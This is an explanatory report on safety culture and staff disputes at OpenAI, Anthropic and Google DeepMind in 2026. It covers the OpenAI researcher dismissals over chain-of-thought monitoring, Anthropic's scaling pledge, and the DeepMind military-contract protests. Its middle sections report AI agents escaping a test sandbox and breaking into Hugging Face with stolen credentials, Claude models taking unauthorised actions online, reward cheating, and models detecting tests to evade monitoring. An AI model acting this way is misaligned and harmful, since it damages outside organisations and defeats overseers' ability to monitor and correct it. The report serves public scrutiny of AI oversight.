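Exit agreements and OpenAI's control over share sales gave many former staff a financial reason to stay quiet, so their polite explanations for leaving are weak evidence of what they really thought. The number who left over safety is therefore somewhere between the number who complained and the total number who left.

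### David Robinson's argument

On 3 October 2026 *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its rules for handling catastrophic risks, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He argued that OpenAI's basic method of making models safe would eventually stop working, whereas most earlier critics had complained that the company neglected safety.

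OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", because the company learns about some weaknesses only when something goes wrong. That is tolerable while failures are small, but he argued that they grow as models become more capable. A chatbot with a bad safeguard may give someone dangerous advice, whereas a group of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) can break into another company.

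Better testing might find the weaknesses earlier, but Robinson said that current tests cannot guarantee safe behaviour after release, and he called the industry's measures of how well models match human values "coarse", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. If companies can't predict failures and they keep getting larger, one may eventually be too large to recover from. He concluded that "the time for trial and error is over".

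One safety employee who resigned from OpenAI wanted labs to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relied on TechCrunch's quotations, reports that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aircraft or reactor safety. He thought company culture mattered as well as particular rules or laws. He also wondered if he should have stayed to change it, but wrote that he and his colleagues had been too busy "sprinting" between launches to consider large changes.

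OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. He said OpenAI was improving the security of its test environments, working more with outside evaluators, and monitoring models earlier in training.

The reply has some substance, because OpenAI has paused work on its most capable models. But the pause came after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, which is the pattern Robinson described. The best-known of these failures happened in testing, before OpenAI released the models involved, so holding back a release would not have prevented it. The improvements to test environments are a better answer to his criticism.

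Robinson's comparison is less convincing, because aviation and nuclear power became safer partly by learning from accidents. A lab that releases nothing for years might miss small failures that would have helped it anticipate larger ones. But Robinson could have accepted some learning from mistakes, since the several layers of protection he proposed are meant to keep failures small enough to learn from.

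### How OpenAI came to dismiss three researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang two days before Robinson's essay appeared. The fullest account is from The Wall Street Journal, which Hindustan Times published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three cared about a safety method called chain-of-thought monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A person or another model can read this text and may find, for example, a plan to cheat on a test. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging companies to preserve the ability to monitor models this way, and Wang was a co-author. The method fails if a model does more of its reasoning in internal calculations that it never writes down. In summer 2026, staff at several labs were discussing model designs that work like this.

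In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face's servers. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown weakness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the agents were looking for information that would help them complete a task. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted more than two days. OpenAI's researchers later used the agents' written reasoning to investigate it.

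At least two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to a letter from members of Congress that cites The New York Times. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter. OpenAI said in October that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That suggests the employees were right to worry, although OpenAI built the monitors knowing what had gone wrong.

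In August, OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate the breach. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made him METR's main technical contact. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, to help analyse the records. Korbak talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and the encrypted messaging app Signal.

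Balesni was drafting a proposal for labs to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Greenblatt had already written a similar one. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from his draft before sharing it. He also discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

On September 1st The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused", though he too warned against a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Security staff questioned Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the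 suspected source. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically.

About a week after the phone checks, OpenAI called the three researchers to separate meetings at 2 p.m. on the same day and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. On 8 October the researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies, asking the company to keep its models' reasoning readable, honour its promise to give outside assessors access, and let staff talk openly with outside researchers. OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed about monitoring and outside assessors but stood by the dismissals.

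### What each side says

In a statement that Financial Express printed in full, OpenAI said the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons. The table compares the main disputed points.

| Point | The researchers | OpenAI | Not disclosed |
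|---|---|---|---|
| The leak about Astra | They deny being the source and say they never gave confidential information to outsiders. Greenblatt also denies leaking to reporters. | It suspected them. It has not publicly said that they were the source. | Whether the inquiry found the source |
| Signal | Korbak says disappearing messages are basic security practice. | It had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason. | What the rule said, and whether other staff broke it |
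| Contact with METR | Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, which was his job. | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator, it told KJZZ. | Which messages broke a rule |
| An executive's inbox | Wang says OpenAI cited her access to it. She had it for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening one email by mistake. | It had no problem with the access itself. | What Wang did wrong |
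| Retaliation | Korbak believes he lost his job for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor agents. | It says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. | How it reached the decision, and who took part |

OpenAI's answer about Wang is the least satisfactory. If the company had no problem with her access to the inbox, it must have dismissed her for another reason, and she says nobody has told her what it was. Its explanation of Korbak's case is also vague. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR in what it told Fortune, but it said the misconduct went "beyond" work with an evaluator, which implies that this work was part of it.

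The researchers' account has gaps too. They don't appear to dispute using an app that OpenAI had not approved, and their deleted messages can no longer be used to confirm that they shared nothing secret. OpenAI also said it had found a breach of trust more serious than anything in their letter. The company had reason to worry about security because police had recently arrested a man accused of bugging one of its meeting rooms.

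OpenAI may have handled the inquiry badly. Balesni wrote that part of him hoped it was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Investigators under pressure to find a leak could have treated ordinary privacy settings as suspicious, even if nobody wanted to punish the three for their views.

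The dismissals may discourage staff from speaking up, whatever the motive was. Korbak said former colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. That is second-hand and comes from someone with a grievance, but staff who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure they are following it. Wang wrote in her post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that others could be next "without being told why". OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing its rules for talking to outside assessors, without discussing the three.

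### Inquiries since October

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. According to Constantin, they also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer.

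California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the Hugging Face attack the "predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and fast development ahead of safety (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). He said it was one of at least 80 incidents. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found. No court has tested the allegations, and the case is mainly about how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public, so it may never show why OpenAI dismissed the three.

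### The earlier dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI had also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher on its Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal.

Aschenbrenner gave a longer account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had removed sensitive material from the document before sending it out for comments. When he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He had earlier sent board members a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. He said OpenAI told him the memo was why it dismissed him rather than warning him. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his departure.

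Aschenbrenner's case resembles Balesni's. Each man says he removed secrets from a document before sharing it with outside researchers, and each had pressed OpenAI's leaders to take a danger more seriously. But Aschenbrenner says he learned which document and which line had caused the trouble, so outsiders can judge whether it sounds serious. Balesni says OpenAI has told him nothing as specific. He also says he had permission for his conversations with Greenblatt, while Aschenbrenner mainly argued that sharing such documents was normal at the time.

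Two similar cases in under three years are a reason to look more closely at how OpenAI enforces its rules. But they don't prove retaliation, because safety researchers work with outsiders more than most staff do, which gives them more chances to break confidentiality rules.

### Which records could show the reason?

Proof that an employee broke a rule would not rule out retaliation, because a company that wants to remove a critic can wait for a real breach and punish it harshly. But a company that only wants to protect its secrets may dismiss a critic for the same breach, and the two cases look the same from outside, so proof that the employee had raised concerns would not establish retaliation either.

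It would help to know how OpenAI treated other people who did the same thing. The figures that follow are invented. Suppose 100 employees used unapproved messaging apps, ten of them had raised safety concerns, and OpenAI dismissed three people, all from those ten. If it had chosen at random from the 100, the chance of that would be less than one in a thousand. But suppose the investigators had looked only at 12 people who had messaged Greenblatt, nine of whom had raised concerns. Three people chosen at random from those 12 would all have raised concerns about 38% of the time. The second comparison is fairer if OpenAI had a good reason to suspect Greenblatt, so the evidence that led investigators to him is very important.

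OpenAI probably holds most of the records that could settle this. Its disciplinary files would show whether someone in sales, for example, kept their job after using Signal with a customer. Dated copies of the policies would show whether the rules were as clear as OpenAI claims. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was still working out its procedures while investigating the Hugging Face breach, so some rules may be newer than the conduct they covered. The written permissions for Korbak and Balesni to talk to outsiders would show whether either of them exceeded his authority. Executives' messages from before the leak inquiry would show whether anyone already wanted the three to leave.

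OpenAI has some good reasons not to publish all the files. They contain other employees' personal details, and a full account of what leaked might disclose the same information again. An outside investigator could read the files in private and publish only the conclusions. A court could also order OpenAI to hand them over if one of the three sued.

The House Democrats asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. OpenAI has said that it never does this, so it will probably repeat that denial. They would learn more by asking who else broke the rules on sensitive information and what happened to them. Their letter is not a subpoena, so OpenAI can decline to answer. Even subpoenas have produced little so far, according to Bonta. He complains that OpenAI answered his with public information and a few dozen redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta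 Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026).

OpenAI's board could order a review without waiting for a lawsuit. The recipients of the three researchers' letter included the company's Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board on critical safety decisions. The committee's part in these events is also unclear. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI when the committee had learned of the agents' breaches, and whether the company had rejected or failed to carry out any of the committee's recommendations.

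## Has Anthropic kept its safety culture as it has grown?

At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly over safety, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic, a competing lab. Dario had been one of the main figures behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models. The founders said they wanted to build a safety-first company from the ground up, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*.

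### Why the founders left OpenAI

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar explanation from several former employees. They said the founders did not trust OpenAI's leaders with such powerful technology and thought those leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Some said personal conflicts between Amodei and Sam Altman also played a part.

Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, found plenty of evidence for the safety explanation, but also years of slights and power struggles, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*. Amodei and Greg Brockman disagreed early on about whether OpenAI might one day sell artificial general intelligence to governments, an idea Amodei found completely unacceptable. Amodei later tried to limit Brockman's influence over the language models. He also felt overlooked,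 for example when he was left out of a meeting with Barack Obama.

Both explanations can be true. If Amodei distrusted Brockman's judgement about who should control powerful AI, he had both a safety reason and a personal one to keep Brockman away from GPT-3. The mix of motives still matters because Anthropic's argument that it should build such AI depends partly on its leaders' low opinion of OpenAI. In early 2026 Amodei compared OpenAI and other competitors to tobacco companies in messages to colleagues, according to Mint's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI*.

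### From forty people to 5,300

In late 2022 about forty people worked in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, roughly 2,300 a year later and 5,300 in September 2026. At least four in five of the current staff have therefore joined since the end of 2024, and more than half joined in 2026.

Growth this fast makes a culture of shared belief harder to keep. Anthropic was a small lab with uncertain prospects in 2022, but by 2026 it was one of the most valuable companies in the world, so more of its recent recruits may have come for the money or the career. New staff also learn a company's habits from their colleagues, most of whom are now new too.

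But the early staff did not all share the same beliefs. Ivan Vendrov, who joined in late 2022, remembers someone saying at lunch that they were all there because they worried about AI destroying humanity. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, somebody changed the subject.

Anthropic tries to keep its staff in agreement through hiring and repetition. It holds culture interviews even for administrative jobs and asked one candidate to read Amodei's essays beforehand, according to Znews' *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*, which summarises a Washington Post report based on accounts from more than ten current and former employees. Amodei also speaks to the whole company twice a month, in talks staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". According to Fortune (2026), he says he is "unfiltered" with staff and admits problems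 openly, which he can do because Anthropic tries to hire people it trusts.

Agreement among staff can help or harm safety, depending on what they agree about. A team that believes AI is dangerous will probably take an alarming test result seriously. But staff may be slower to question their leaders' strategy if they all believe it is right, and the nuclear experts who defined safety culture wanted staff to question things.

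The evidence on whether Anthropic's staff feel free to speak up is mixed. One former employee told the Post that Anthropic had dismissed someone it identified as the source of a leak about Amodei's views on funding from the Middle East. The company declined to comment. But Vendrov found the leadership very responsive to criticism, and Fortune (2026) reported that two researchers still at Anthropic publicly backed some of Jacob Coxon's claims when he resigned.

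Nolan reports that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. Her account of life inside the company comes from three former employees and two people familiar with the company. That is enough to show that a problem exists, but too few people to show how common it is in a company of 5,300.

Staff movements in 2025 suggested that Anthropic's culture was still attractive. SignalFire, which also measured Anthropic's high retention, found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1 (Fortune, 2025). That was before most of Anthropic's growth, and some of those engineers may have moved for equity.

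### What three former employees describe

In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes a junior job he started there in October 2022. He had expected to help decide how Anthropic would use AI for good, but found that it had mostly made those decisions already. It was pursuing products such as automated customer support, whose revenue would help it raise money to train larger models and do more research. He also doubted that its alignment research would work on much more capable systems, but his colleagues argued so persuasively that he blamed himself for not having better arguments. When he told his manager that he wasn't working on projects he believed in, the manager advised him to work longer hours and do those as well.

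NDTV reports that Vendrov resigned in April 2023, before any of his equity had vested. He wrote down very little at the time, so he gives the gist of conversations from memory. He says he chose emotionally intense moments, partly because he could share them without breaking the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. He also says he has little idea what Anthropic is like now. Even so, his account is a reason to doubt that growth alone created the conflict between safety and business, since he felt that conflict when everyone fitted on two floors.

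Much more recently, Jacob Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he feared for the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said that models now detect when they are being tested, which makes them harder to monitor.

Coxon's statement that he had seen no compromise is fairly credible, because it weakens his case against the company. But he had worked there for only four months and may not have been present for the decisions that mattered. He resigned two months before his first equity would have vested, so he had no financial reason to protect Anthropic. He still owned equity in OpenAI, though he criticised both companies.

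Shaya Zarkesh was at Anthropic much longer, from October 2024 until he resigned in the summer of 2026. He worked on training models to use computers and rose to lead a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that good intentions can lead staff to accept more risk, because those who believe Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromising on safety easier to justify. He was disturbed by how much it seemed to take for Anthropic to make a decision that might put it behind its competitors.

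Zarkesh thinks the same belief distorts how staff see other companies. He argues that they have a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI, because a kinder view would make Anthropic's own speed harder to defend. He wrote that he did not fully recognise his own motivated reasoning until he left. Coxon had similarly described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. A former employee quoted in The Week's *Anthropic* said that many staff think it is responsible for the company to gain more power, because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit.

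Zarkesh's letter is more useful as a description of how people at Anthropic think than as proof of particular failures. His examples of weakened safety policies are public, and he formed part of his opinion after leaving, through hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. He also gives Anthropic a lot of credit for its safety research and for some costly decisions in 2026.

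Mrinank Sharma, a more senior safety researcher who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, gave less explanation when he resigned in February 2026. He warned that the world was "in peril". Landymore's *Doom and Gloom* found hints of internal tension in his resignation letter but almost no specifics, so the letter reveals little about the company's culture.

### Does a careful lab at the frontier make AI safer?

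Anthropic justifies building powerful models with what Amodei calls a "race to the top", explained most fully in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other labs can adopt. He argues that good practices help Anthropic win recruits and customers, which pushes competitors to copy them, and that its published risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry. Amodei says this works best if Anthropic is the leading company, but admits that being ahead speeds up the field.

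Many critics accept part of this. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success helps it influence policy. But CA23 thinks Anthropic's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead to pause for safety research. On current evidence, CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

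Others have broken with the company altogether. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, now helps run Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler doesn't say how many, and he used to work for a competitor. On the day Anthropic listed, Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters who were calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI autonomously.

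A calculation with invented figures shows how Adler's claim could be true even of a company known for caution. Suppose AI becomes able to improve itself without human help in 2029, and the chance that people lose control of it is 10% if Anthropic gets there first and 20% if a rival does. If each is equally likely to be first, the overall risk is 15%. Without Anthropic, the rival would face less competition and get there in 2031, and two more years of safety research would reduce the risk to 12%. Anthropic's existence would then have raised the risk from 12% to 15%, even though it was the safer company.

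If Anthropic's example also leads the rival to adopt better safeguards, and these cut the rival's risk in 2029 from 20% to below 14%, Anthropic has made the world safer. The argument therefore depends on how much Anthropic speeds up the field and how much it improves safety at other labs, and nobody knows the size of either effect.

There is some evidence for both. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like an employee's, and a White House accord later that month encouraged similar steps across the industry. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face probably also helped persuade people. On the other side, Zarkesh says that Anthropic's progress pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement, and that Chinese labs advanced by training their models on Claude's answers.

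An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to show that a lab can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained "true to our vision", but did not address whether Anthropic speeds up the race. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

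### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

If tests suggested that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic's old policy would have required it to stop. Under the new policy, if OpenAI were a month behind, Anthropic could decide that a month is not a significant lead and continue. A promise to stop matters most in a close race, when stopping would set a lab back most, because a lab with a long lead can pause with little risk even if it has promised nothing.

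Nathan Calvin, of the AI safety advocacy group Encode AI, listed the change among nine actions that he thought undermined Anthropic's commitments (reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz, 2026). He also criticised a weaker set of rules that Anthropic had created alongside the policy, because those rules had no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Another item on his list was a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

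Amodei replied that Anthropic had handled some of these matters badly, but defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility. He listed sacrifices of his own, including supporting a California AI safety law, adopting strict biological safeguards, and delaying the release of Mythos. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

The race to the top is a better defence of the change than flexibility. If Anthropic stops alone, less careful labs continue, and it loses the revenue and influence that let it raise standards. But the same argument applied when Anthropic made the pledge. The change is good evidence for Zarkesh's description of the company, in which staying at the frontier outweighs earlier promises, though it doesn't show that Anthropic is wrong to want to stay there.

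Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for slower progress. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He had changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators immediately, but said that limiting the pace of progress would need coordination between companies and help from governments.

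### What Anthropic paused in 2026

Anthropic has also held back some work without waiting for competitors. It delayed the general release of Mythos from February to June, and Amodei later said Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. But delaying a release mainly costs revenue, and doesn't stop the lab from using the model to develop the next one.

The summer pauses affected training itself. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for testing, and an outside company's test environment mistakenly gave them internet access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately allowed internet access (Anthropic, *Improving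 our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

Anthropic stopped external cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also suspended the riskier parts of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the time Anthropic announced the pauses on 31 August, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both partly blamed reinforcement learning for their incidents, because a model can learn to earn its reward by cheating (Fortune, 2026).

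These pauses show that Anthropic was still willing to stop some work after dropping its pledge. But they were short and partial, and came after models had broken into other people's systems. OpenAI also paused some of its work that summer, so Anthropic's pauses don't show whether it would stop while a close competitor carried on.

Anthropic was franker in some of its explanations of the incidents than in others. It told Congress that the incidents were best explained by a misconfiguration, rather than as evidence that its models had misaligned goals, a claim it later walked back. In a separate assessment, it admitted that its pre-release checks had failed to warn it of misalignment "of this severity", and said it had added tests for that behaviour. Ideally, a company with a strong safety culture would have been as frank the first time, but Anthropic did correct itself in public.

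According to Gizmodo, Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work from early April, and put this ahead of other work, including research, where necessary. That is a sacrifice for a company selling products in a fast-moving market, though better security also protects its business.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had also moved more than 100 staff from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

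Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that outsiders cannot verify the delay because they never saw the original date. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and it released new models on 9 November. The article still argues that some delay happened, since a false statement in a prospectus would be legally risky. Embedded evaluators should be able to verify the next delay if Anthropic lets them see its training schedule and publish what they find.

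The choices Amodei cites were expensive, but Anthropic is still at the frontier. They also look small compared with how much it has sped up. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. At that rate, a year's work is worth two years at the old speed, and losing six weeks of it would still leave about 21 months' worth. On the day of the listing, Amodei similarly compared AI to a car that used to go at 60 miles an hour and could now go at 200, and suggested driving at 90.

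## What has been reported at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI?

The longest-running staff dispute at Google DeepMind is over military contracts. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. It withdrew that promise in February 2025, as Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports.

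Nearly 200 DeepMind staff signed a letter in 2024 calling on Google to drop its military contracts, TIME reported. They also wanted a review of how armed forces were using DeepMind's technology and a new governance body. Google took no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*.

### The Pentagon letters of 2026

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and in February 2026 it told Anthropic to lift its contractual bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, even though the Pentagon threatened to label it a "supply chain risk", which would lose the company business with military contractors.

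Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to refuse the same terms. They argued that the Pentagon was counting on each company's fear that the other would give in. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 160 signatories from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the evening of 26 February. *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) counted 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI two days later. That was about 2% of OpenAI's staff and 0.3% of the nearly 200,000 people at Google's parent company, most of whom don't work on AI.

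OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal on 27 February, and Caitlin Kalinowski resigned over it the following week. Altman admitted on 2 March that OpenAI had rushed the announcement, and said the company would add explicit limits on surveillance of Americans.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, organised a separate appeal to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. The New York Times reported more than 100 signatories, according to The Decoder. Turner (2026) says in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that about 250 people signed; the newspaper may have seen an earlier count. In March, Dean and a small group of colleagues signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

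The brief made some Pentagon officials warier of Google, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. They feared the company would sign a deal and then back out, as it had in 2018. Staff pressure may therefore have delayed a deal. In April more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. More than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed the request openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. News of a signed deal came out on 27 April.

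Nolan (2026) contrasts this defeat with the success of the 2018 revolt, when Google gave up a contract. Refusing probably looked more dangerous in 2026, because the government had just tried to cut a competitor off from its customers. Turner had warned managers about this risk, pointing to Google's many government contracts and its antitrust cases. He says senior managers kept assuring him that Google would not sign.

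### What Google agreed to

The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that the contract restricts domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no right to control or veto what the Pentagon does, according to The Information, as cited in Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*.

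If an officer used Gemini to rank 300 possible targets and approved them all within an hour, at 12 seconds each, the Pentagon could call that appropriate oversight. Google could not stop it and probably would not know, because classified networks are cut off from the internet. ICTbusiness reported in *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* that signatories of the April letter had made this argument for refusing all classified work.

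Google replied that it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also says it checks public-sector contracts against its AI principles. Turner notes that the company stopped bidding for one drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. He doubts such a review can work for an "all lawful use" deal, because Google has to approve the deal without knowing the uses.

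Turner had tried to get something more enforceable. He wrote a 25-page proposal under which Google's chief scientist would appoint a body to review contracts. If Pichai overruled this body, a yearly report to AI staff would disclose it. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, passed the proposal to two senior policy staff. Turner says they never gave him an assessment.

He resigned in June. His objection was partly about technical safety. Google's plans for catching a deceptive model rely heavily on people reading its written reasoning, and he expects nobody with the right training to do this on a military network.

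Turner knew of one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. Dean left Google by early August but has not publicly linked his departure to the Pentagon. In October, two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned over military work, according to Financial Express's *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Liguori, who had worked on electricity grids, also objected to Google's contracts with Israel and told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could no longer work for a company that was going to help kill people.

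### The union drive in London

In May 2026, DeepMind staff in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Recognition would create the first union at a frontier lab, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The staff wanted Google to end US and Israeli military use of its AI, restore the 2018 promise, set up an independent ethics body, and give them the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

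Only CWU members at DeepMind voted, although several headlines announced that the staff had voted to unionise. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that 98% of the CWU members backed the move, but does not give the number of members. Google accurately replied that there had been no vote to unionise. On 20 May it declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through a public mediator (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)).

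After the talks failed, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which cites WIRED. A CWU official said management had treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), which is sympathetic to the union, reported that by 1 December organisers expected a vote soon among about 1,200 people in London.

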